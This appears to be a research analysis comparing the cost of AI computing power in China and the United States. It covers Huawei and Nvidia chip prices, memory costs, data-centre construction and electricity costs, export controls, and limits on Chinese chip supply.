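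American buyers also pay more for memory, but it makes up less of the price of their chips. At $15 a gigabyte, the B300's 288 gigabytes cost about $4,300, or 11% of a $40,000 chip. Memory bought at the Chinese price makes up 29% of Huawei's September price for the 950DT. Another doubling of memory prices would therefore raise chip prices for Huawei's customers by more than twice the percentage it would for Nvidia's. Memory prices are affecting Nvidia too, and it is cutting the memory in next year's flagship, the Rubin Ultra. Early reports said that chip would have a terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

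American prices have probably risen since early 2026 as well. In late November, dealers in China were offering eight-chip B300 servers for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). That implies a US price of $570,000 to $680,000 per server, or $71,000 to $85,000 per chip, including its share of the other parts. If the chip were $40,000 and the other parts added 38%, as they do in an H100 server, the total would be only $55,000 per chip.

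If American hyperscalers paid those implied prices, the Chinese disadvantage at Huawei's September price would fall from 4.6 times to between 3.0 and 3.6 times measured by operations, and from 1.9 times to between 1.2 and 1.5 times measured by bandwidth. They probably pay less, because they order tens of thousands of chips at a time, while the price of a single server is closer to retail.

### Nvidia chips inside China

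Chinese firms can also buy some Nvidia hardware, at prices that differ widely by chip and by whether the sale is legal.

| Nvidia hardware in China | Price | Cost per H100e | Bandwidth per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $15,000–25,000 | $100,000–167,000 | 160–267 TB/s |
| H200 card, October 2026 | 437,350 yuan ($65,300) | at least $65,000 | 74 TB/s |
| B300 server, November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | up to $170,000 | 19 TB/s or more |

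The H20 costs about seven to twelve times as much per operation as a GB200 rack, based on the H20 price range from AsiaAI.FYI. Its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, and its cost per unit of bandwidth is roughly the same as the rack's. It is therefore a poor purchase for training but a reasonable one for generating text.

H200 prices are uncertain. ChinaTalk's figure of $450,000 for an eight-chip server falls within a range of $322,500 to $500,000, and large buyers negotiate discounts that they don't publish. The US government also takes 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Nvidia could absorb that fee and leave the price unchanged, but to keep its own revenue per server the same, it would have to raise the price by a third, because it keeps only 75 cents of each dollar. A server could therefore cost anywhere from $322,500 to $667,000 before any scarcity premium.

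By autumn, H200s in China carried a large scarcity premium. In late October, a Chinese quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about triple its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. The price in the table comes from a university tender that month for two H200 cards, a plug-in version somewhat slower than the chips in Nvidia's servers. Neither figure shows what ByteDance or Tencent pays. Both companies received their first licensed H200s in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and few of the chips have entered the mainland since.

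Export rules probably explain only part of the increase, since the H200 would have become much more expensive in China even without a China-specific shortage. Rental prices rose 143% for the H200 and 111% for the B200 between January and October 2026, according to data from the investment firm a16z in 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026).

The black-market premium on newer chips is much larger and has grown quickly. Traders told the Financial Times in June that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan (roughly $600,000). It reached $2.8 million by early November (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*) and up to $3.4 million by the end of that month. Even five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price, to as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). At that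 price, an A100 server with the usual eight chips costs about $32,000 per H100e, which is less than the price of a new H200 card.

These prices are for small lots, so they reflect what a desperate buyer will pay for one more server. They are a poor estimate of the average cost to a platform firm that orders tens of thousands of Huawei chips.

### Chips that the buyers design themselves

Google and Amazon avoid part of Nvidia's price by designing their own accelerators. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e and has 7.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, close to a B300. Amazon rates its Trainium3 at about 2,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 1.3 H100e, with 4.9 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

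The saving comes from the supplier's gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia's was about 75% in its 2025 financial year. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. A company that has an equivalent chip made for itself pays the $10,000 plus a margin to any design partner, such as Broadcom for Google. It also pays its own engineers, but much of that expense counts as research spending rather than capex.

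Google and Amazon don't publish what their in-house chips cost them, so the effect of those chips on American compute per dollar has to be assumed. If a quarter of the American hyperscalers' accelerator spending goes to in-house chips that cost half as much per H100e as Nvidia's, the average dollar buys 25% more compute than it would at Nvidia's prices, and a Chinese disadvantage of 1.9 times becomes 2.4. Comparisons based only on Nvidia's prices therefore understate the Chinese disadvantage.

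Like Google, Alibaba and Baidu avoid paying another designer's profit margin by designing their own chips, Alibaba through its unit T-Head and Baidu through its subsidiary Kunlunxin. These chips cost their parent companies less than chips that Huawei or Cambricon sells at a profit. But the saving is probably smaller than Google's, because more of the cost lies in parts, such as memory, that are expensive for every Chinese designer. Epoch AI expects both companies to compete with Huawei for the output of CXMT, China's largest memory maker. At five times the assumed overseas price, the memory for a 96-gigabyte chip would cost about $7,200, compared with $1,400 abroad.

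Chinese accelerators differ in software, number formats and networking, so a company that uses many designs can't easily combine them into one large cluster, as Cunningham (2026) explains in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. In-house chips are most useful for separate jobs, such as serving customers or running small experiments.

### Measured performance on Ascend

Specifications give a wide range for Huawei's disadvantage, and measurements narrow it for inference. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek. On 1 December 2026, it published its software for running models on Ascend chips and operating data from its live service on 950DT clusters, according to 鉅亨網's *#昇騰950DT 新聞*. Each chip earned 118 yuan an hour running the model V4.1 Flash. Bernstein's comparison figure for Nvidia's GB200 was 318 yuan, or 2.7 times as much.

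If customers pay the same price per token, revenue is a good proxy for speed. The GB200 has about the same bandwidth and 8-bit speed as the B300, so its lead should be between two and five times. The 2.7 figure is nearer the memory-limited end. DeepSeek's engineers have tuned this software closely to the Ascend chip, and a less skilled operator would probably do worse.

Bernstein also calculated that in China, Huawei's system takes 11.4 months to earn back its cost and Nvidia's takes 18.1, assuming the chips are busy 60% of the time. Huawei's lead depends on a GB200 price three times the American one, though Chinese commentators took it as a victory over Nvidia. At the American price, and with the same revenue, the Nvidia system would pay for itself in about six months, 1.9 times as fast as Huawei's. Comparing peak operations at early-2026 prices gave the same ratio.

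The payback figures also provide a rough check on Huawei's prices. If running costs are small, the figures imply that a GB200 in China costs about 4.3 times as much as an Ascend 950. At three times an American cost of $36,000 to $42,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack, a GB200 in China would cost $108,000 to $125,000. Dividing by 4.3 gives $25,000 to $29,000 for an Ascend 950 with its share of the system. Bernstein therefore seems to have used a price well below Huawei's September asking price. At the asking price, and with other parts adding the same 38% as in an Nvidia server, the disadvantage in inference would be about 3.5 times instead of 1.9 times.

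Cunningham's engineering model gives similar results for speed. It puts a GB300, the B300 as sold in Nvidia's rack-scale systems, at 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference output of a 950DT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's, which Cunningham considers a reasonable planning figure for inference. The model also suggests that the GB300 and 950DT use about the same energy per token, while the older 910C uses about three times as much.

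The AI developer MiniMax says its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens a second per Huawei 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But MiniMax compared different models, and it built M4 to run efficiently on Huawei's hardware. The result shows that good model design can make up for a weaker chip, though the same effort might also speed up a model on Nvidia's chips.

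Software can matter more than the chip. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which one GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at the same response speed for each user. A comparison that doesn't control for software can therefore be wrong by a factor of about five, as large as the gap in peak speed between the two companies' chips.

Experts disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's and expects the real performance gap to be wider than the gap in specifications. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR in October, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature, partly because of DeepSeek's contributions. DeepSeek's revenue figures support Shan and Patel's view for inference, at least when a very capable team writes the software.

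For training, the evidence is weaker and less favorable to Huawei. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 delivers eight to ten times the training output of a 910C or 950DT, although its peak speed is only five times as high, because Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures. Huawei's best-documented figure is 30% of peak speed, from a run with about 6,000 chips. At the reported chip prices, Cunningham's range means that a dollar spent on GB300s buys three to nine times as much training output as a dollar spent on the Huawei chips. The gap would be much smaller using ChinaTalk's figure of 200 operations per byte for training, since memory would then limit both chips, but ChinaTalk's calculation leaves out networking.

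### The next generation

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its bandwidth would be 2.4 times the 950DT's, and 快科技 expects its computing speed to be twice as high. The chip would offer more bandwidth and computing speed per dollar if it cost less than twice as much as a 950DT. The price of memory makes that harder, because 288 gigabytes would cost about $21,600 at the assumed Chinese price, more than the whole price of a 950DT in DeepSeek's order.

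Nvidia's Rubin, due to ship in the second half of 2026, performs about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, 2.6 times as many as the B300, and reads 22 terabytes a second from memory. At any price below about $104,000 per chip, it will give American buyers more 4-bit operations per dollar than a B300 at $40,000. If both companies meet their specifications, Nvidia's lead per chip will grow from 6.8 to about 9 times in 4-bit operations, but only from 2.0 to 2.3 times in memory bandwidth.

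## How much do cheaper buildings and electricity narrow the gap?

Cheaper buildings offset part of Chinese firms' disadvantage on chips, but cheaper electricity offsets almost none of it. At early-2026 prices, a Chinese data centre filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems delivered about 77% as much computing power per dollar as an American one filled with Nvidia racks. With American building costs, the figure would have been 63%. Huawei has since raised its prices, which makes the ratio much less certain. For running finished models on Huawei's newest chip, it ranges from 48% to about 100%, depending on what the buyer pays.

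### Building costs

In early 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that building a data centre, without its servers, costs $5.5–6.5 million per megawatt in China and $8–12 million in the United States. The midpoints are $6 million and $10 million.

Newer surveys give higher figures for both countries. For mainland China, the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 guide gives a range of $5.6–8.6 million, with a mid-range cost of $7.1 million, according to TechNode Global. The firm's guide for the United States and Canada gives $8.9–23.3 million, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. The *Midyear Outlook* from CBRE, another property firm, puts the most demanding American projects at $14–16 million in mid-2026. The Chinese and American figures aren't strictly comparable, because Cushman & Wakefield's Chinese costs are for a mid-specification building, and a hall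 for AI servers needs more power and cooling than that.

The lowest reported cost is for Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, one of China's main data-centre hubs. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the energy company Envision delivered the first 120 megawatts there in August 2026 at a fifth of US costs. A fifth of the US figure of $10–15 million per megawatt would be $2–3 million. Few other Chinese builders could probably match that, because Envision makes or designs much of the power equipment itself and accepts thin returns on data centres that create demand for its electricity and equipment. Part of the low cost may therefore be a subsidy from Envision's other businesses.

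Labour is plentiful in China. When Tan and colleagues visited in September, nearly 30,000 construction workers were on site across 22 data-centre projects in the zone around Galaxy. The cold climate also lowers costs by letting Galaxy do without a central chiller plant. Regional governments reduce costs further by offering land, infrastructure subsidies and tax incentives, according to a Moody's report summarised in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

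The difference in building costs is probably growing. Cushman & Wakefield found that North American costs per megawatt had risen 21% since late 2024. Power equipment is the largest item there, and the price of switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, has climbed 60%. In China, Tan and colleagues found that data-centre construction costs keep falling. Arcadis' *International Construction Costs 2026*, which covers the wider building market, found falling prices only in mainland China and Hong Kong.

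### Construction time

Chinese companies routinely deliver 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that building a data center in the United States takes about three years (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*).

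Huang's comparison overstates the difference for AI. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some Chinese projects are no faster. Epoch AI found that the first five buildings at the operator VNET's campus in Ulanqab took roughly a year each, but it expects the next four to take about two years.

American projects are also prone to delay. In May 2026, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* predicted that only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. A delay is expensive if the owner has already bought the chips. If $5.6 billion of Nvidia racks, enough for a 400-megawatt site, have a useful life of three years and sit idle for six months, the owner loses a sixth of their value, or about $0.9 billion. That is more than half of the $1.6 billion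 that a Chinese company saves on building a site that size.

### Electricity prices

Industrial customers paid about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's early-2026 averages. Prices vary about as much within China as between the two countries. Data centres in Ulanqab can pay as little as 0.35 yuan (5.2 cents), while customers in eastern China generally pay more than 0.6 yuan (9 cents), according to 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). A data centre in eastern China therefore has no price advantage over the average American one.

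Ulanqab's climate reduces the bill further. The average temperature is 4.3°C, so operators can use natural cooling for almost ten months of the year and cut their energy use by 20–30%, according to 沈 (2026), in *Token与土豆齐飞，乌兰察布藏不住了*.

China's bigger advantage is its spare generating capacity. This will reach about 400 gigawatts by 2030, three times what all the world's data centres are likely to need, according to a forecast in Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). 沈 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028. A shortage that large would limit how fast American companies can turn spending into working data centres, even if it added little to the cost of each one.

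### Where purchasing power matters

Economists often convert Chinese spending at purchasing-power parity, an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. This adjustment suits labour and concrete, which builders buy at local prices. A data-centre operator earns about $22,000 a year in China and more than $120,000 in the United States, according to ChinaTalk, so the same sum buys more than five times as much of this work in China.

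The adjustment doesn't suit chips, because Nvidia sells on a world market and Chinese buyers get no discount for their country's low wages. Export rules make the same chips more expensive in China, and Huawei's own chips depend on memory that costs several times the overseas price.

Most of the money also goes to chips and servers. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* divides AI capex for 2026, as projected that March, into $494 billion for computing hardware (65%), $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. In Ulanqab, GPUs and other core parts make up 40–50% of a project's investment, according to 沈. Only 10–15% stays in the local economy, mainly as payment for land, building work and electricity.

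Applying a single adjustment to the whole budget therefore overstates Chinese spending. Suppose Chinese firms spend 17% as much as American ones. Buildings cost $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the US. If everything were cheaper by the same proportion, that 17% would be equivalent to 28%. But buildings account for only 37% of the capital cost of ChinaTalk's example site, described below. Adjusting only that share gives 21%, before accounting for the weaker chips.

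### A 400-megawatt data centre in each country

ChinaTalk compared the full cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre and running it for three years. The size matches Microsoft's Fairwater 1 site in Wisconsin. Cooling and other building loads take about 10% of the power, and conventional processors and storage take 48 megawatts. The remaining 312 megawatts can run 2,154 Nvidia GB200 racks, 520 Huawei CloudMatrix systems or about 29,500 servers with eight H200 chips each.

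| | US site, GB200 | Chinese site, CloudMatrix | Chinese site, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity, three years | $0.59 billion | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff, three years | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.03 billion |
| **Total** | **$10.4 billion** | **$6.9 billion** | **$16.6 billion** |
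| Output, petaFLOPS | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| PetaFLOPS per $1 million | 23.9 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
| Compute per dollar, US = 100% | 100% | 77% | 57% |

The output figures assume a workload of 200 operations per byte, with memory bandwidth limiting every system. Using peak 8-bit speed instead lowers the Chinese ratios to 59% for the CloudMatrix site and 38% for the H200 site.

ChinaTalk's claim that using H200s gives near parity holds only for output per site. The H200 site produces 91% as much as the American one but costs 60% more. Even at $322,500 per server, the lowest price ChinaTalk considers, it would deliver only 74% as much output per dollar as the American site.

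How much cheap construction helps depends on which estimates of building costs are right. The table below keeps ChinaTalk's early-2026 hardware prices and changes only the building costs.

| Building cost per megawatt | CloudMatrix compute per dollar, US = 100% |
|---|---|
| $10 million in both countries | 63% |
| $10 million in the US, $6 million in China | 77% |
| $15 million in the US, $7.1 million in China | 86% |
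| $10 million in the US, $2 million in China | 100% |

The third row uses the newer surveys, with CBRE's figure for demanding American projects. The last row applies Galaxy's "fifth of US costs" to all of China. At that price, construction savings would have fully offset Huawei's disadvantage in early 2026, but one unusually cheap campus is weak evidence for a national average.

The example also charges the whole cost of the building to three years of use, although a building can outlast several generations of chips. If the building lasts 15 years, only a fifth of its cost belongs to those three years, and the Chinese ratio is 74%, compared with 69% at American building costs. Cheaper construction then adds five percentage points instead of 14. The full cost is still right for comparing a year's capex, because companies record all of it when they build.

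ChinaTalk's hardware bill also leaves out conventional servers and storage and, for the rack-scale systems, the networking between racks. The American site costs $24 million per megawatt to build and equip, while Amazon's New Carlisle site costs about $32 million. If whatever makes up the $8 million difference costs the same in China, the Chinese ratio falls from 77% to 69%.

Epoch AI's cost estimates for Chinese sites can't show how much local savings narrow the gap. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a cost of $6.4 billion for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power, or $38 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for the VNET campus in Ulanqab also come to $38 million per megawatt. Epoch AI therefore probably multiplies each site's power by a standard cost per megawatt, which would hide any local saving.

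### Why cheap electricity makes little difference

Electricity is only 5–6% of the total cost in ChinaTalk's example. S&P Global's *China Data Centers* (2025) puts it at at least 40–50% of operating costs, which exclude chips and construction.

Electricity for the CloudMatrix site costs about $240 million less over three years than electricity for the American site. But the CloudMatrix site gets only about half as much computing power from the same power supply, so its electricity costs about 15% more per petaFLOPS. At eastern Chinese prices, it would cost nearly twice as much. Even free electricity would raise the site's compute per dollar only from 77% to 81% of the American level.

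Huawei's newer 950DT chip removes much of this handicap, since by Cunningham's estimate it roughly matches Nvidia's GB300 in energy per token. An operator with cheap power would therefore pay less for electricity per token, but the saving is small compared with the cost of the hardware. 虎嗅网 estimates that a one-gigawatt project in Ulanqab can save almost 500 million yuan ($75 million) a year by connecting directly to wind and solar farms. Over three years, that is just over 1% of the $16 billion it costs to build and equip a gigawatt of CloudMatrix capacity at ChinaTalk's prices.

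A comparison outside China also suggests that location has a limited effect on total cost. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that a 100-megawatt data center costs about the same to build and run in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, although individual costs differ.

### The same comparison at late-2026 prices

The chip prices and performance estimates from the previous section allow a rough update of the example for Nvidia's GB300 and Huawei's 950DT.

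If a GB300 rack draws as much power as a GB200 rack, the American site holds about 155,000 GB300s. With chips at $40,000 each and other server parts adding 38%, the whole site costs $13.3 billion over three years. A 950DT produces about a third as many tokens as a GB300 and uses about the same energy per token. The Chinese site can therefore power about 481,000 950DTs and match the American site's total output, at a cost that depends on Huawei's price for the chip.

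| Price of a 950DT | Cost of the Chinese site | Inference per dollar, US = 100% | H100e per dollar, US = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 (DeepSeek's order) | $13.4 billion | 100% | 62% |
| $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $16.1 billion | 83% | 52% |
| $37,255 (September asking price) | $27.5 billion | 48% | 30% |

A company ordering chips in late 2026 probably pays closer to the September price than to DeepSeek's. American buyers may also be paying more than $40,000 per chip. US server prices work out to $71,000 to $85,000 per chip, including the server's other parts, and at those prices the 48% becomes 57–65%.

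The calculation relies on modelled energy use, so the percentages in the inference column are less certain than they look. It also overstates Huawei's performance in training. Cunningham puts the GB300's lead there at eight- to tenfold, which would put the Chinese site at 15–39% of the American level per dollar.

Cheap buildings matter less as chips become more expensive. At the September price, hardware makes up 90% of the Chinese site's cost, so paying American building costs would lower its inference per dollar only from 48% to 46%. The newer figures of $15 million and $7.1 million per megawatt would raise it to 55%.

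### Goldman's case for a smaller gap

Goldman Sachs argues that capex makes China look further behind than it is. In a chart note reproduced by 华尔街见闻, it compares the 13% spending ratio for 2026 with installed data-centre capacity, which in China was 60% of the American level in mid-2025. Goldman says the two figures differ because Chinese data centres are much cheaper to build and the government leads a large part of the spending.

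Cheaper construction narrows the gap only a little. At ChinaTalk's prices, $1 billion builds and equips 61 megawatts of data center capacity in China and 42 megawatts in the United States. Chinese hyperscalers spend 13% as much as US ones, so at these prices their spending buys 19% as much capacity. If Chinese buildings cost nothing, that figure would still be only 31%.

Government spending could explain about as much again. Goldman's note cites a plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks, including data centres, between 2026 and 2030, or about $60 billion a year. Adding all of it to Goldman's Chinese total of $100 billion would raise the spending ratio to 21% and the capacity ratio to 31%. This is generous to China, since some of the money will pay for networks rather than data centres and the American total has no equivalent addition.

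Other companies also own many of the buildings that Chinese platform firms use. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, suggests that China's big technology firms may rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own, but notes that this needs more investigation. Everlyn and colleagues give firmer evidence, reporting that state telecoms firms own a third of national capacity and that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of it but rents nearly all of that space. The landlord pays for the building, so ByteDance's capex can go mostly to servers. American firms rent data centres too, and the six largest had about $1.2 trillion of lease commitments by August 2026, according to the Moody's report cited by Caixin Global.

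The remaining difference arises because the $100 billion is one year's spending, while the 60% describes everything in place in mid-2025, including many data centres from before the AI boom.

### National capacity in gigawatts

Other estimates also put Chinese data-centre capacity at around half the American level. The McKinsey figures come from its *Colocation data centers*, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) figures come from the same Moody's report.

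| Estimate | Date | China | US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | mid-2025 | | | 60% |
| McKinsey | 2025 | 20 GW | 36 GW | 56% |
| IEA | end of 2025 | 28 GW | 52 GW | 54% |
| Everlyn and colleagues | end of 2026 | over 24 GW | 56 GW | 43% |

The levels depend heavily on what each organisation counts. The IEA's Chinese figure for 2025 is higher than Everlyn and colleagues' figure for a year later, even though the industry grew in between. Cushman & Wakefield counts only 4.7 gigawatts of operational capacity in mainland China, according to TechNode Global. Everlyn and colleagues say that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. The ratios between the two countries are more consistent, probably because each organisation applies similar rules to both.

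The IEA expects China to have 67 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 and the United States 100. China's capacity would rise to two-thirds of the US level, but the gap would widen from 24 to 33 gigawatts.

Vacancy is the usual reason for discounting Chinese data-centre capacity, and some evidence supports it. Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy rates and fierce price competition among Chinese developers. In the United States, occupancy of leased data centres is near record highs in most markets, according to Goldman Sachs' *How AI is transforming data centers and ramping up power demand*.

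Counting announced projects overstates Chinese capacity even more than counting empty halls does. By June 2026, companies had committed to 12.5 gigawatts in Ulanqab, more than the 10 gigawatts first planned for OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. But only about 1.2 gigawatts was operating, and about 66% of that was in use, according to Goldman figures in 虎嗅网's *我的五线老家成了“Token之都”* (2026). That means about 0.8 gigawatts was in use, or 6% of the amount committed.

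National electricity use suggests that vacancy explains less than these examples imply. Chinese data centres used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to 虎嗅网. That averages 19 gigawatts, nearly 70% of the IEA's figure for Chinese capacity. Goldman Sachs puts American data-centre demand in 2025 at 31 gigawatts, or 60% of the IEA's figure for American capacity. The two demand figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but they don't indicate that China's data centres as a whole are emptier than America's.

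Less efficient chips are a better-documented reason. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site had 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts of IT power. Adding 10% for cooling and other building loads gives about 430 H100e per megawatt of total power. New Carlisle has about 640, so Horinger gets two-thirds as much compute from each megawatt. In ChinaTalk's example, the CloudMatrix site has 40% as many H100e as the GB200 site, although its bandwidth-limited output is 52% as high. If AI servers filled the same share of data centres in both countries, multiplying Everlyn and colleagues' capacity ratio of 43% by the H100e range of 40–67% would put Chinese computing power at 17–29% of the American level.

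Cheaper buildings and electricity probably don't narrow the gap. Most data-centre capacity still serves ordinary computing, such as websites, storage and business software. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs' *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* forecast that AI's share of the market would double to 30% within two years, which implies about 15% at the time. McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* reports a September 2025 survey in which AI made up around 30% of data-centre workloads in the Asia-Pacific region. Neither source separates China from the United States, but the history of the two industries suggests a lower share in China. State telecoms firms dominated the Chinese market in the 2010s, and developers built mainly for many small customers. American developers have spent years building campuses of several hundred megawatts for a few very large customers.

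The newest Chinese sites are used more heavily for AI. In Ulanqab, more than 90% of the working computing power is for AI, according to 沈, but Ulanqab's 1.2 gigawatts is about 5% of the national total. If AI's share of Chinese capacity is half its share in the United States, the 17–29% falls to 9–14%, and the gap in gigawatts is no smaller than the gap in dollars.

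## Is chip supply or money the tighter limit on Chinese firms?

Chip supply was the tighter limit in late 2026. Chinese firms ordered far more accelerators than suppliers would deliver, and they paid rising prices for those they received. Money is getting tighter too. Alibaba and Tencent had a combined free cash flow of minus 104 billion yuan ($15 billion) in the third quarter. Money could become the tighter limit in 2028, or earlier if Beijing lets in more Nvidia chips.

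### Which Nvidia chips China can buy

A price comparison holds only if buyers can get chips at the quoted price. Chinese firms' access to Nvidia's chips has depended on the US government since 2022 and, more recently, on the Chinese government.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bars the A100 and H100. Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links between chips. |
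| October 2023 | The US bars those too. Nvidia designs the H20. |
| April 2025 | The US requires licences for the H20, which stops sales. |
| July 2025 | The US agrees to license the H20 again, but Beijing discourages firms from buying it. |
| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the H200. |
| January 2026 | The US starts to review H200 exports case by case. |
| August 2026 | The first licensed H200s reach ByteDance and Tencent. |
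| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China. |

US licensing was not the main obstacle in 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But he told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Ten Chinese firms have US approval. Each may buy up to 100,000 chips, according to James, but most of the chips must stay outside mainland China.

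Beijing has been stricter because it wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In July, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the Hong Kong stock would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

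Nvidia's reported sales look too small for the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips, which came from two unnamed people. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 to $60,000 each, that is 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales.

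As of December, the US still allows H200 exports case by case, but Nvidia has no plans to ship more and Beijing hasn't approved large imports. Blackwell data-centre chips such as the B300 remain banned. The newest US rule, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November, mainly restricts renting chips abroad, but it also affects manufacturing. Chip factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. The rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This will probably make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made in Taiwan.

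### Orders that Nvidia can't fill

The best evidence of unmet demand is that Chinese firms are rushing to buy a weaker product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, workstation graphics cards slow enough to comply with the export rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The orders are worth over $35 billion, nearly twice the capex of Alibaba and Tencent in the third quarter.

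Kwon (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that orders from all Chinese companies exceed six million cards, while Nvidia can supply at most three million worldwide in 2027. Nvidia has told some customers to expect 5–10% of their orders, with commercial shipments starting in the first quarter of 2027. If the three firms received a tenth of their orders, they would spend only about $3.5 billion.

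The size of the orders may overstate demand, since a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of what it orders has a reason to order more than it needs. The change in which cards buyers will accept is better evidence of demand. In 2025, Chinese firms avoided a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it was too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued that card, and its price in China has doubled.

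### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s (880,000 H100e), just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share is at most 6%. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power produced by Chinese chip designers, so their combined total would be about 1.1 million H100e.

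Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory. The chip counts below come from Epoch AI, and the H100e figures are calculated from its speed ratings.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
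| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide 43% of Huawei's computing power this year. Most of that HBM comes from a stockpile of about 13 million stacks that Chinese firms built up in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling estimate is much weaker because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

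### Why memory is the bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked and connected vertically, with each stack linked to the processor through thousands of fine connections. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has only begun to produce it in volume. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei has to share this supply with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share falls from 75% to 65% over the period.

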